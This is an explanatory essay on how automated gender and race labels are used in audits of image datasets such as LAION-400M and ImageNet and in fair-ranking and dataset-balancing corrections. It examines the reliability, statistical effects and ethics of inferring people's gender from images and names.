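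Automatic image descriptions, like automatic gender labels, need to be checked against human judgments. *ContextBias* (2026) uses software to measure visual attributes in pictures from FLUX.1, SDXL, SD 3.5 and Qwen-Image. Three annotators answered 23 questions about each of 120 sets of ten pictures. They agreed with one another on 91.4% of answers, and the software agreed with their consensus on 82.6%. *ContextBias* presents this as evidence that the method is reliable. The overall rate is not enough for a gender audit, because software that overlooked a stethoscope more often when a woman was wearing it would report a difference that was not in the pictures.

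## The audit of LAION-400M: predicted labels for 200 million people in images

Image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures. If a generator draws mostly men, an auditor may want to know whether its training pictures also showed mostly men. LAION-400M is a widely used public collection of about 400 million pictures and captions from the web. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* assigned gender labels to about 200 million of the people detected in it. Nobody could check that many labels by hand, so we can judge the reliability of the findings only from a few small tests.

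### How earlier audits labelled ImageNet

ImageNet is an older collection of 14 million pictures that researchers used to train much of the image-recognition software of the 2010s. In *Auditing ImageNet*, Dulhanty and Wong (2019) ran a face detector and a gender classifier on its most used part, 1.28 million pictures, and reported that the classifier labeled 41.6% of the faces as female.

Dulhanty and Wong also tested their classifier on the *Gender Shades* portraits. It labelled every man correctly, but only 83.6% of women and 69.0% of darker-skinned women. They warned that their labels would be biased and offered them as a baseline for better classifiers. The bias could account for the whole shortage of women. If the classifier made the same errors on ImageNet as on the portraits, the true share of women would be 49.8%. On a second test set, it labelled 94.2% of men and 88.0% of women correctly,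 and those error rates would give a true share of 43.5%.

*Large image datasets* (2020) combined these results with those of other models. It counted 73,746 men and 26,840 women (27%) in ImageNet, and took the high disagreement between models as a sign that such tools are fragile on unfamiliar pictures. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) instead paid crowd workers to label ImageNet's pictures of people. An earlier attempt used a face detector to find the people, but a detector that misses more people from one group skews the sample before anyone labels it.

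### From detected people to gender labels

Hiring crowd workers to label LAION-400M would be far too expensive, so Girrbach and colleagues automated every step. The object detector YOLO11 first drew a box around each person. The researchers set it to accept doubtful detections because they preferred extra boxes to missed people. An annotator checked 200 pictures and found that 82.5% were fully correct, 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box.

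Next, Girrbach and colleagues removed boxes whose shorter side was under 30 pixels, which cut the number of boxes from about 277 million to 199,931,986. They chose this limit using PHASE, a set of 35,347 people in web pictures that crowd workers had labeled for *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023). They shrank 1,286 of these pictures step by step and found that a vision-language model's gender labels still matched the workers' 90% of the time when the shorter side was 30 pixels.

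A minimum size limit can distort a count if one group appears in the background more often. In PHASE, women and men took up similar amounts of space in images, but darker-skinned people took up less than lighter-skinned people. The limit may therefore have removed a larger share of darker-skinned people.

Three vision-language models, InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6, then labelled a sample of 3 million boxes. They could answer "male", "female", "mixed" (both in one box) or "unclear", and the prompt told them to name a gender only if they were sure. All three gave the same answer for about 2.18 million boxes, or 73%. The researchers drew 25,000 pictures each for "male", "female" and "unclear" from these boxes. LLaVA hardly ever answered "mixed", so a fourth model replaced it for that label.

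Finally, the researchers trained a smaller classifier on 80,000 of the resulting 100,000 pictures and ran it on all 199.9 million boxes. It labelled about 42% of them male and 35% female. Excluding the boxes labelled "mixed" or "unclear", about 45.5% were labelled female.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The researchers tested the classifier on pictures they had held back from training and on two outside datasets with human labels, PHASE and *FACET* (2023).

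| Test pictures | Who supplied the correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 held-back boxes from LAION-400M | Vision-language models | 97.2% |
| PHASE | Crowd workers, three per person | 95% |
| *FACET* | Annotators in six countries | 90% |

The first figure measures how often the classifier agrees with the vision-language models, because their answers served as the correct labels. It also excludes almost all the boxes on which the models disagreed, which are probably harder to label. If 27% of all boxes are contested, as in the sample, and the classifier labels 70% of those correctly, its overall accuracy would be about 90%. The real share of contested boxes may be higher or lower, because the researchers built the sample from equal numbers of boxes provisionally labeled male, female and unclear.

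A test can deliberately include hard cases. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of discarded data-centre hardware, also uses models to label its training pictures, but people labelled its test pictures. Up to a quarter of the test pictures in each class came from cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the picture's source. The model labels matched the human ones 77.9% of the time. The researchers point out that this figure understates agreement across the whole collection, but it shows how reliable the labels are where they are most doubtful. Girrbach and colleagues could have drawn a similar test from their roughly 800,000 contested boxes.

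Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. These were text questions, so the 60% figure doesn't carry over to gender labels, but the finding is a reason to doubt that three models cancel out each other's mistakes.

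*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The paper tested four models, including relatives of the InternVL and LLaVA models in the LAION audit, on generated pictures of people at work whose faces and bodies gave no clue to gender. When asked to guess "male" or "female", all four models labeled every firefighter and 88% to 97% of hairdressers "male". The figures had no correct gender, but a rule that accepts unanimous answers would have accepted most of these guesses because the models leaned the same way.

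The LAION prompt allowed the answer "unclear", which should have prevented most such guesses. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked only what the person was doing, three of the models almost always avoided gendered words, but LLaVA still called 80% of the delivery drivers male. Requiring three models to agree helps, because two answers of "unclear" would keep the picture out of the "male" training set. But the classifier still had to label similar pictures in the full collection without having trained on the contested ones.

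The PHASE result is better evidence because people supplied the labels. All three crowd workers agreed on the gender of 92.5% of the people in the main part of PHASE. PHASE is an easier test than the full collection in one respect, because Garcia and colleagues kept only boxes of more than 5,000 pixels, over five times the area of the smallest boxes in the LAION audit. The 95% is also an overall figure, and the results for women and men could differ. About 64% of the people in PHASE are men, so if every error were a woman labelled male, recall for women would be 86%.

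On *FACET*, accuracy fell to 90%. Girrbach and colleagues blame errors in *FACET*'s labels, since several other models also disagreed with 10% to 13% of those labels and some looked wrong on inspection. They may be partly right, but agreement among models doesn't show that the human labels are wrong if the models share errors. *FACET*'s annotators came from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan, and some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in how people perceive gender.

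Two people also labelled 648 boxes from LAION-400M. The classifier never labelled someone male whom they labelled female, or the reverse. If about 160 of the boxes showed women, the true rate of such confusions among women could still be as high as about 2%. The disagreements were over boxes that the classifier labelled male or female and a person labelled "unclear" or "mixed". In these boxes, the researchers found that the classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the body was hidden.

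So the labels are good for people whose gender looks obvious to others. That fits the results of *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), where every model tested matched human judgements of perceived gender more than 94% of the time on a set of pictures that were mostly clear about it. The main risk is in labelling people whom a careful observer would have left unlabelled.

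### Race and ethnicity: what happens with seven groups

The audit also sorted people into seven racial or ethnic groups plus "unclear". The two annotators agreed much less about these labels, with a kappa of 0.654. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotators had used all eight labels equally often, they would have agreed on 12.5% of pictures by chance. Their kappa of 0.654 would then mean they agreed on about 70% of pictures. No classifier could always match both annotators, because they sometimes disagreed with each other. The average kappa between the classifier and the annotators was 0.638, so the classifier agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

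Garcia and colleagues found an even larger contrast in PHASE, where kappa was 0.89 for gender and 0.41 for ethnicity. Part of the difference comes from the ethnicity categories, which mix skin colour, geography and culture. Skin tone gives a cleaner test of how the number of labels affects agreement. With six skin types, all three workers agreed on 27% of people and kappa was 0.24. When the researchers merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker", full agreement rose to 80% and kappa to 0.59, because merging the labels hid most of the disagreements in the same answers.

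A wider set of labels for perceived gender would probably have the same problem, especially if neighbouring labels overlap, as "feminine" and "androgynous" do. Annotators agreed often on two gender labels partly because they had so few choices.

Consensus labelling can also make a difficult category look easy. To find training pictures for each racial group, the researchers searched captions for related words, such as country names, and kept a picture only if all three models chose the group the caption suggested. A third of the candidate pictures for "Black" passed, but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". Yet the finished classifier recognised 91% of the test pictures in both groups. The test for "Latino" included only people who looked typical enough for all three models to label them "Latino", so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would recognise people in the other 97.3%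 of the candidates.

### Which findings would survive label errors?

The simplest finding is that the collection shows more men than women. If the true split were even, confusing women with men could produce this result only if the classifier's error rate were nine percentage points higher for women than for men, which the check of 648 boxes makes very unlikely. A more serious possibility is that many boxes labelled male show people of no recognisable gender. The surplus of men would disappear if this were true of a sixth of the boxes labelled male and none of those labelled female. That seems a lot, but the published checks do not rule it out.

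The researchers also ran their classifiers on CC12M, another web collection, and found a similar mix of people. This suggests that LAION-400M is not unusual, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because the same classifiers would make the same mistakes on both.

Girrbach and colleagues collected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "arrest". Compared with the whole dataset, the share of men in these images was 57% higher, the share of Black people 51% higher, and the share of people labelled Middle Eastern 206% higher, or about three times as high. The shares of White and East Asian people were 22% lower. These figures show who appears alongside such words in data used to train models, not who committed crimes. A caption about an arrest may describe a police officer, and the list includes "battery", which usually has a different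 meaning.

If men made up half of the comparison group, a rise of 57% would bring their share to 78.5%. If the crime pictures actually showed equal numbers of men and women, the classifier would have to label 57% of the women male to produce that figure, far more than any of the checks suggests for clearly visible people. If its error rates were the same with and without crime words, the errors would shrink the measured difference, and the true association would be stronger.

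But errors may be more common in pictures with crime-related captions. A picture captioned "burglar" or "hacker" may well show someone in a mask or hood, leaving the classifier only clothing to go by. If the classifier labeled such figures "male" in 40 of every 100 crime pictures, and the other 60 were evenly split, the audit would report 70% men, 40% more than in an even split. The association between men and crime words would probably remain if these errors were corrected, but its size is uncertain. Checking a few hundred of these pictures by hand would show how common masked or hooded figures are.

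The result for Middle Eastern people is less certain because a few errors can greatly change a small group's share. If the group made up 3% of people, the classifier could triple that share by mislabeling about 6% of everyone else as Middle Eastern. The two annotators disagreed about race far more often than that, and "Middle Eastern" was one of the labels they often confused with others. The classifier might also react to a headscarf or a desert uniform, which could be more common in pictures captioned "terrorist". An excess is plausible, but people would need to check the factor of three separately.

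The audit's most original result links LAION-400M to models trained on it or on similar data. For each of about 2,300 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers calculated the share of women in pictures with that word in the caption. They measured how strongly CLIP associated the same word with pictures of women or men. They also generated up to 500 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion and calculated the share that showed women.

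Words that appeared more often with women in the data also tended to be more strongly associated with women in the models. The claim that co-occurrence counts predict 60% to 70% of gender bias means that a straight line through these results accounted for roughly that share of the variation between words. The researchers did not retrain a model on changed data, so the result doesn't show that the data caused that share of the bias. The two versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of a larger LAION collection, which the researchers assumed to be similar to LAION-400M.

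If the classifier has the same error rates for every word, the measured share of women is a linear function of the true share, so the errors don't change the quality of the fit in this result. Errors that differ randomly between words would usually weaken the fit, making the reported relationship weaker than the true one.

Shared labelling errors could artificially strengthen the relationship between gender skew in the training data and in the models. InternVL3 helped to label the training data and also labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures. If it tended to label anyone in an apron as a woman, jobs with aprons would look female in both. The CLIP test offers some protection against this, because the researchers repeated it with pictures from PHASE, which have human labels, and with a separate collection of faces. A fitted line accounted for 64% of the variation with PHASE and 57% with the faces,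 compared with 71% with pictures from LAION-400M. Most of the relationship in the CLIP test therefore does not depend on using the same labels for the training data and the test pictures.

The published 95% confidence intervals for these results are narrow because chance has little effect with so many images. The intervals don't account for any systematic labelling error, which would remain even if the researchers added more images.

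### The people without a label

Girrbach and colleagues say they left out a non-binary label because pictures seldom reveal that identity and models and people rarely use the label. *FACET* did offer one, and its annotators, judging by appearance, applied it to 95 of about 50,000 people.

If 1% of the roughly 200 million people labeled are non-binary, the audit gave about 2 million people a label that doesn't describe their gender. The audit therefore cannot show whether captions describe non-binary people in more hostile or sexual terms than others, and anyone who used its labels to build a balanced dataset would balance only women and men.

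Researchers can also study this through captions. Girrbach and colleagues mention earlier research on how often queer identity terms in LAION-400M appear with sexualised content. Searching for such terms misses everyone whose identity isn't stated in the caption, but it doesn't require guessing anyone's gender from a picture.

### A statistical test that allows for wrong labels

The LAION audit reports its classifier's accuracy separately from its findings. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, instead build the classifier's errors into their test of whether a collection of faces contains equal numbers of women and men. They replace some predicted labels with coin flips (5% of them if the classifier is 95% accurate). They then calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true shares were equal. They repeat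 this with new coin flips and take the median p-value.

To compare women and men, for example by skin type, the audit randomly relabels some predicted women as men and some predicted men as women, at a rate based on the classifier's precision. It also replaces some predicted skin types with types drawn from faces that people have labelled.

Lafargue and colleagues tried allowing for classifier errors in audits of 10,000 generated faces and 1,500 celebrity photographs, for which they had human labels. When they tested whether a single group had its expected share, they found no significant difference in 20 of 135 cases, compared with six when they ignored the errors. In comparisons between women and men, allowing for errors changed 88 of 126 results, and 84 of those changes made the audit more lenient. In 70 tests on the generated faces, the method still reported 11 differences that the human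 labels did not support.

The researchers acknowledge the leniency and defend it by arguing that too many false alarms would put people off using the tool. That is a questionable priority for an audit, whose purpose is to find disparities. The method is lenient because wrong labels that are unrelated to the outcome already shrink a gap between women and men, and switching more labels at random shrinks it again. With two groups of equal size and a precision of 95% for each, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 9, and the extra switching would reduce it to 8.1. A gap that remains significant after this is more credible, but the method moves the estimate further from the true gap.

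Random replacement also fails when a classifier's errors mostly go in one direction. In the earlier example based on Face++, half of the darker-skinned people were women, but the tool labeled only 33.1% as women. Its accuracy in that group was 82.4%, so the method would replace 17.6% of the labels with coin flips. This would raise the share of women to only 36.1%, and with 2,000 people the test would still find a shortage of women that did not exist. Correcting the share with separate error rates for women and men would give the true 50%.

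Replacing 5% of LAION-400M's male and female labels with coin flips would raise the share of women from 45.5% to 45.7%. With so many boxes, the test would still find a statistically significant shortage of women, but it would not show how many of the people labelled male were too hidden for anyone to see their gender.

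## Acting on predicted gender: rankings and balanced datasets

Companies and researchers also use predicted gender to correct unfairness, for example by moving women up a list of job candidates or by training a model on equal numbers of pictures of women and men. A wrong label distorts a figure in an audit, but when the label is used to rank candidates, a mislabeled woman can lose her place on the list.

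### A guaranteed share of the top places

When a recruiter searches LinkedIn for candidates, software scores the matching candidates and ranks them from highest to lowest. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn adjusts this list. If 40% of the matching candidates are women, at least four of the first ten places and eight of the first 20 must go to women. In general, a group that makes up a share p of the candidates must get at least p × k of the first k places, rounded down.

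The software fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the software gives the next place to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it chooses the highest-scoring remaining candidate from all groups that have not reached their maximum, which is p × k rounded up.

LinkedIn tested this for three weeks in 2018. The share of searches that met the minimum for each gender rose from 33% to 95%, with no significant change in how many messages recruiters sent. LinkedIn then adopted the method for all recruiters. But according to an appendix to the paper, the system counts candidates by *inferred* gender. If the test relied on the same labels, as seems likely, the 95% figure is based on the genders LinkedIn's software assigned to candidates.

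Even with perfect labels, the rule does little for very small groups. If 1% of candidates are non-binary, the rule doesn't guarantee them any place in the top 99.

### Ten places and two wrong labels

Suppose ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the score used to rank them favours men. The men are numbered M1 to M10 and the women W1 to W10, from highest score to lowest. Half of the applicants are women, so five of the first ten places should go to women. The classifier makes two mistakes, labelling M6 a woman and W2 a man.

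| Place | Score alone | Corrected with true labels | Corrected with predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 | M1 | M1 |
| 2 | M2 | W1 | M6 |
| 3 | M3 | M2 | M2 |
| 4 | M4 | W2 | W1 |
| 5 | M5 | M3 | M3 |
| 6 | M6 | W3 | W3 |
| 7 | M7 | M4 | M4 |
| 8 | W1 | W4 | W4 |
| 9 | M8 | M5 | M5 |
| 10 | W2 | W5 | W5 |
| Women | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The last column meets the quota with five women by predicted label, but it contains only four by self-reported gender. W2 loses her place to M6. She would have come fourth with true labels and tenth with no correction, so a correction meant to help women has pushed the second-best woman off the list. An audit that used the same predicted labels would also count five women and miss the error.

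### Chess players, founders and riders

In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) measured how such mistakes affect longer lists. They used another of LinkedIn's algorithms, which guarantees the same minimum but also reorders people already on the list to keep high scores near the top.

One study simulated people from three or four racial groups, gave them random scores, and mislabelled some of them before re-ranking the list for fairness. Label accuracy ranged from 10% to 100%. The more labels were wrong, the less fair the re-ranked list became, and in some cases the original list was fairer. The average quality of the people near the top hardly changed, so a company that checked only whether recruiters still found good candidates would not notice that the correction had failed.

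The three case studies used real rankings: 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 US start-up founders by funding, and 1,115 equestrian athletes by their official ranking. Everyone ranked had stated their gender, with only two options, and crowd workers had judged their race from photographs. Ghosh and colleagues compared the original rankings with versions corrected using these labels and versions corrected using predicted labels. The predictions came either from Genderize.io for gender and one of three name-based tools for race, or from DeepFace for both.

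In the chess ranking, White and Asian men held more than their share of the top places. Re-ranking with the stated or perceived labels corrected this, mainly by moving White women up a long way. Predicted labels produced much less fair lists, and one combination of name tools did worse than no correction. High-rated men whom the tools had labelled women took up places reserved for women, so women would get less of a reader's attention than in the original ranking.

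A few errors can harm a small group. One tool labelled 17 White and Asian men as Hispanic and three Hispanic men as White, which left Hispanic men with a smaller share of the top chess places than they had before the correction. The tools labelled five of the founders as Hispanic men, and all five were White or Asian.

The equestrian list came out much better on average, and predicted labels gave results close to those from stated and perceived labels. But most of the tools misclassified Asian men as White men, so Asian men stayed under-represented. Some White women were labelled as Asian men and rose sharply in the list.

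Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to feed inferred demographics into fair-ranking algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate. They don't set a threshold, and the equestrian case suggests that no single threshold would work, because the same tools came close to the right result on one list and failed on another.

### When an imperfect correction beats none

Women may still be better off with a flawed correction than with a biased list. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, by Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022). They scored lists from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal numbers from each group throughout the top places. They compared their own algorithm, which uses predicted probabilities, with several that use hard labels.

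| Test | No correction | Hard labels | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated list | 0.75 | 0.68 or less | 0.81 |
| Chess players | below about 0.53 | about 0.61 | about 0.67 |

In the simulation, 40% of the people labelled as members of the smaller group did not belong to it, compared with 10% for the larger group. Correcting the list with these hard labels made it less fair. Every correction helped on the chess data from Ghosh and colleagues. One likely reason is that the chess list started much further from the target, so even unreliable labels could move it in the right direction. The targets also differed, since Mehrotra and Vishnoi wanted equal numbers from four broad groups (White and non-White men and women), while Ghosh and colleagues wanted each smaller group's share of the list to match its share of the players.

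The probability method limits the *expected* number of people from each group, which is the sum of their probabilities. It did best even though the probabilities were poor. Only 31% of the chess players with a predicted probability above 75% of being non-White men actually were non-White men. But in a short list, the actual number can differ substantially from the expected number. Ten people who each have a 50% chance of being a woman count as five women, yet there is a 17% chance that at most three of them are. Ghosh and colleagues object that being fair on average over many lists may be acceptable for online dating but not for hiring.

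A correction can also help women on average while harming the women whom the tool misclassifies. Suppose the tool from the hiring example, which correctly classifies 80% of women and 95% of men, is applied to 500 women and 500 men, and that men are three times as likely as women to score above each relevant cut-off. Without a correction, women get 25 of the top 100 places. A correction based on true labels would give them 50, while one based on predicted labels gives them about 40, which is more than half of the improvement that true labels would bring.

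All of that gain goes to the women labelled correctly, who now hold 36 places instead of 20, while the 100 women labelled "man" hold four instead of five. The biased score still decides the order within each labelled group, so men labelled "woman" rise to the top of one group and women labelled "man" sink in the other. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves more generally that making predictions equal across the most likely labels does not always make them equal across the true groups.

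The results in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) seem more encouraging. The researchers trained 14 classifiers to predict outcomes such as employment or law-school admission, after randomly flipping between 10% and 90% of the sex labels. Several correction methods stayed accurate and fair at every level. But labels carry no information about sex when half of them are flipped at random, so if a method is just as fair then, its fairness probably doesn't come from the labels. One of the most consistent methods used no sex labels at all. The researchers point out that a developer would still need some good demographic data to check that such a method works and keeps working.

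An imperfect correction is therefore easiest to justify when the original list is far from its target and the tool classifies the group it is supposed to help about as accurately as it classifies others. Using probabilities instead of hard labels strengthens the case. Even then, someone has to check the corrected list against self-reported gender, including where it ranks people the tool misclassified. A tool with two labels cannot correct the list for non-binary people.

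### Balancing a dataset

Developers can also use gender labels to change a model's training data. The LAION-400M audit found that models' gender bias largely follows their training data, so training on equal numbers of women and men seems like a natural remedy.

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained models to name the objects or actions in pictures from two collections, COCO and imSitu, but not the gender of the people shown. They then trained a second program to guess a person's gender from the models' answers alone. Even correct answers give some information about gender, because in COCO, for example, pictures with plates show women more often than men. The researchers therefore also measured how well the program could guess from correct answers with random mistakes added to match the model's accuracy. The difference between the two results shows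 how much the model exaggerates the connection between gender and the objects or actions in the picture.

| | COCO, all | COCO, balanced | imSitu, all | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
| Pictures of women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
| Gender guessed from the model's answers | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Gender guessed from equally accurate answers with random mistakes | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
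| Difference (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

In the balanced versions, each object or action appeared about equally often with women and with men, but the exaggeration did not shrink. Balancing did help at least on COCO, where gender became harder to predict from the model's answers. Part of that change may have come from the model's lower accuracy, since the balanced set was much smaller.

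Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on unlabelled details in the pictures. For example, even if a dataset shows as many men cooking as women, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking if children often appear in the cooking pictures. Because children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will then label women as cooking too often. An auditor cannot balance the dataset for children, or for any other unlabelled detail, without knowing which pictures contain them.

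Other evidence is more favorable to balancing. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) measured whether CLIP matched 8,000 general pictures more closely to "man" than to "woman", and found that balanced training data reduced this bias. Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training had a large effect. This bias is simpler than the one in Wang and colleagues' test, and closer to what balancing controls directly.

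A related method adds training examples with the gender changed. In *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), this reduced the gender gap of vision-language models by 6%, so it too left most of the gap.

### Predicting gender with the person removed

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) show how many such details there are in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*. They trained classifiers to tell pictures of women from pictures of men after removing more and more of each picture. They measured performance with AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random picture of a woman a higher "female" score than a random picture of a man. Guessing would give 50%.

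| What the classifier received (COCO pictures) | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Picture with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Only the positions of points on the body | 64.8% |
| Only the picture's average colour | 58.0% |

Colour probably helps because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. Using equal numbers of women and men didn't remove this difference in surroundings, and the result with the person covered was almost the same, at 69.4%.

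This also makes it risky to balance a dataset with *predicted* labels. If a classifier relies partly on the scene, it may label a small or half-hidden woman on a football pitch "man" and a similar man in a kitchen "woman". Choosing equal numbers by label could then leave out some of the women in unusual settings, whose images would have done most to weaken the stereotype. The risk is smaller for clearly visible people. Meister and colleagues found that their classifier could confidently identify a tennis player as a woman when given the whole image.

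Removing every trace of gender isn't a practical alternative. Meister and colleagues found that 76.8% of the pixels removed by Wang and colleagues' method for hiding gender in pictures came from the background, including objects that a model might need to recognise. They add that differences between pictures of women and men are not always harmful, and that people must decide which ones matter for a given use.

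### Wrong labels, wrong attribute, wrong remedy

A better classifier helps when a correction fails because the labels are wrong, as they were for W2 and for the men labelled as women in the chess ranking.

An accurate label does not help if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose a company reserves half of the places on a shortlist for women and uses a face classifier that matches strangers' judgements perfectly. The company would exclude a trans woman from those places if strangers take her for a man. If recruiters instead react to the gender they associate with a name, a correction based on even a correct record of each person's gender identity could go to the wrong people.

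Even when the labels and the count are both right, people can be depicted or treated in harmful ways. In COCO, the poses that the classifier associated most strongly with men were active, such as jumping or playing a sport, while those it associated with women were mostly still. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women could keep that pattern. Mehrotra and Vishnoi acknowledge that quotas in image search likewise do not prevent misleading portrayals, even if every group gets enough places.

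*Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) warns that reordering a ranked list based on a flawed score can give a misleading impression of fairness. Even when the list is balanced, a recruiter may still contact mostly men. In LinkedIn's test, recruiters saw more balanced lists and the total number of messages hardly changed. Geyik and colleagues don't report how many messages went to women, so the test doesn't show whether recruiters contacted more women.

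## When auditors may infer gender and when they should ask

Moving a job candidate up a list based on gender requires a gender label for that candidate, while an audit usually needs only a total or an average. Researchers disagree about whether this difference makes inferring gender acceptable. Some reject it for nearly any purpose, others accept it under certain conditions, and most would rather ask people their gender where they can.

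### The case against inferring anyone's gender

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) reviewed 58 papers on recognising gender from faces, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading pattern-recognition outlets. Of these, 55 treated gender as binary, 42 as unchangeable, and 35 as physiological. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a person their software had labelled female was "a man in a wig". Keyes sometimes relied on slight evidence, for example counting a paper as treating gender as unchangeable because it listed gender with age and race as biological traits, but the number of papers that treated gender as binary is harder to dispute.

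Keyes also read 12 papers that used such software to study people, mostly on social networks. None mentioned trans people or the limits of the software's categories. One compared Face++'s labels with Twitter profiles. The two matched for 82% of the 2,433 users who described themselves with words such as "wife" or "mom", and for 86% of the 2,033 who used words such as "father" or "dude". Another paper cited tests like this as a reason to trust Face++, although they imply that it misses about one person in six.

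Keyes's main argument is that people know their own gender, and software that assigns one without their consent overrides that knowledge even when the label is right. Training the software on more trans people would therefore not solve the problem. Keyes advises designers not to build or use gender classifiers, and to consider first whether a task needs gender at all. For example, a shop can recommend clothes based on what a customer has looked at.

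The worst harms Keyes describes come from software that acts on individuals, such as an alarm that alerts staff when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a toilet, or a billboard that switches to dresses when a trans man walks past. An audit that publishes one percentage doesn't act on individuals in this way. But the argument about self-knowledge still applies to audits, and so does the practical warning that researchers who choose a two-label tool tend to ask questions that assume two genders. All 12 papers treated gender as binary in the rest of their work as well.

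For social networks, Keyes suggests using what people disclose, such as pronouns, trans-specific hashtags or "enby", an informal word for a non-binary person. This respects people's own descriptions but leaves out anyone who discloses nothing. A trans woman who fears harassment may keep her profile blank, so a harassment audit that relies on profiles could miss some of the people it most needs to include.

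### Names of real and invented people

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, reach a similar conclusion about names but distinguish between uses. They accept studies of what a language model associates with a name, such as whether it links "Marius" with "he". They find it marginally acceptable to test a model with invented people whose names stand for a gender, because nobody gets misgendered. However, such a test still reinforces the idea that names reveal gender. They reject inferring real people's gender from names alone.

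Gautam and colleagues object to inferring gender from names partly on scientific grounds. They say nobody should take a name tool's results seriously without checking its error rate, which researchers can learn in a new population only by asking people there. They also object to the two common ways of handling unclear names because both distort the results. One gives everyone with the name the majority label, and the other drops the name.

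Gautam and colleagues' ethical objection is that errors harm people, and that most of the errors affect people who are already marginalized. They give an example from their own field, language technology, where two researchers published a list of authors' names in 2012 and labeled each one "male" or "female." Later studies reused the list, including Van Buskirk and colleagues' test of their name tool. According to Gautam and colleagues, the list misgenders some scientists and includes some under names they no longer use.

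Their rule is stricter than is statistically necessary. They say that papers by people called Madeleine and Marius cannot provide trustworthy evidence about gender in a field unless "those specific individuals" state their gender. But an auditor can estimate the share of women without asking every author. If 1,000 randomly chosen authors all answered, the estimate would be within about three percentage points of the true share.

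A good random sample of answers also weakens the case for inference, because it already gives the auditor an estimate, and inferred labels for everyone else can at most make that estimate more precise. Inferred labels help most when the auditor wants to compare many small groups, such as single journals or years, because a sample would contain only a few people from each.

Gautam and colleagues also allow studies of how people *perceive* names. Perception matters for audits because an employer reading a list of applicants reacts to their names. Gautam and colleagues criticise a study of research papers for using the same labels to count women among authors, which is a question about identity, and to study who gets cited, which is partly a question about perception.

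### Five rules for using name tools

Lockhart and colleagues, who surveyed scholars to test tools that infer gender from names, take a middle position. They offer five principles and say that the data and the question determine which apply.

The first option is not to infer gender at all, because sometimes nobody should use a gender classifier. Lockhart and colleagues point out that scholars are generally content not to infer sexuality, disability or class from names, even though the information might be useful.

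Auditors should match the method to the cause they are studying. A tool that classifies people by name measures what others might assume about them, so it suits a study of whether journals reject papers by authors with East Asian names, but not a study of identity or legal status.

The third is to use knowledge of the particular population. In one Indonesian district, whether a family chooses Javanese, Indonesian or Arabic names strongly indicates how religious it is. Researchers used this pattern to build an accurate tool, but it would fail in many other places.

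The fourth is to use the tool only for groups on which it does well. This reduces wrong labels but can make an audit less useful. Genderize.io did badly on Chinese women, so an auditor following this rule would exclude Chinese scholars and could say nothing about how Chinese women fare. Lockhart and colleagues accept that some questions will go unanswered. That is reasonable if the auditor states the exclusion in the report's main finding. If the auditor still claims to describe "women in science", readers will not know that the audit left out Chinese women.

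The fifth is to report only totals or averages, and to survey part of the population to measure their error. Lockhart and colleagues warn against using the labels to explain individual outcomes in a statistical model, because the errors are concentrated among people who also differ in ethnicity, sexuality and disability. They suggest that tool makers could return only totals, and label names missing from their data differently from names common among both women and men.

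### Legitimacy and validity

Dong and Wang separate the question of whether inferring gender is legitimate from the question of whether it gives a valid measurement. They use this distinction to reconcile two intuitions that seem to conflict. One is that it is wrong to assume a stranger's gender. The other is that a woman or non-binary person who sees a room full of apparent men at a computer science conference has noticed something real, without asking anyone there.

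They call an inference illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. They argue that every inference does this to some degree, because it replaces the person's own judgement with someone else's, strengthens the idea that certain looks or names belong to certain genders, and sorts people into a fixed set of labels. Software makes the second problem worse, because people can challenge one another's expectations in conversation, but a classifier's dividing line stays fixed until the developer changes it.

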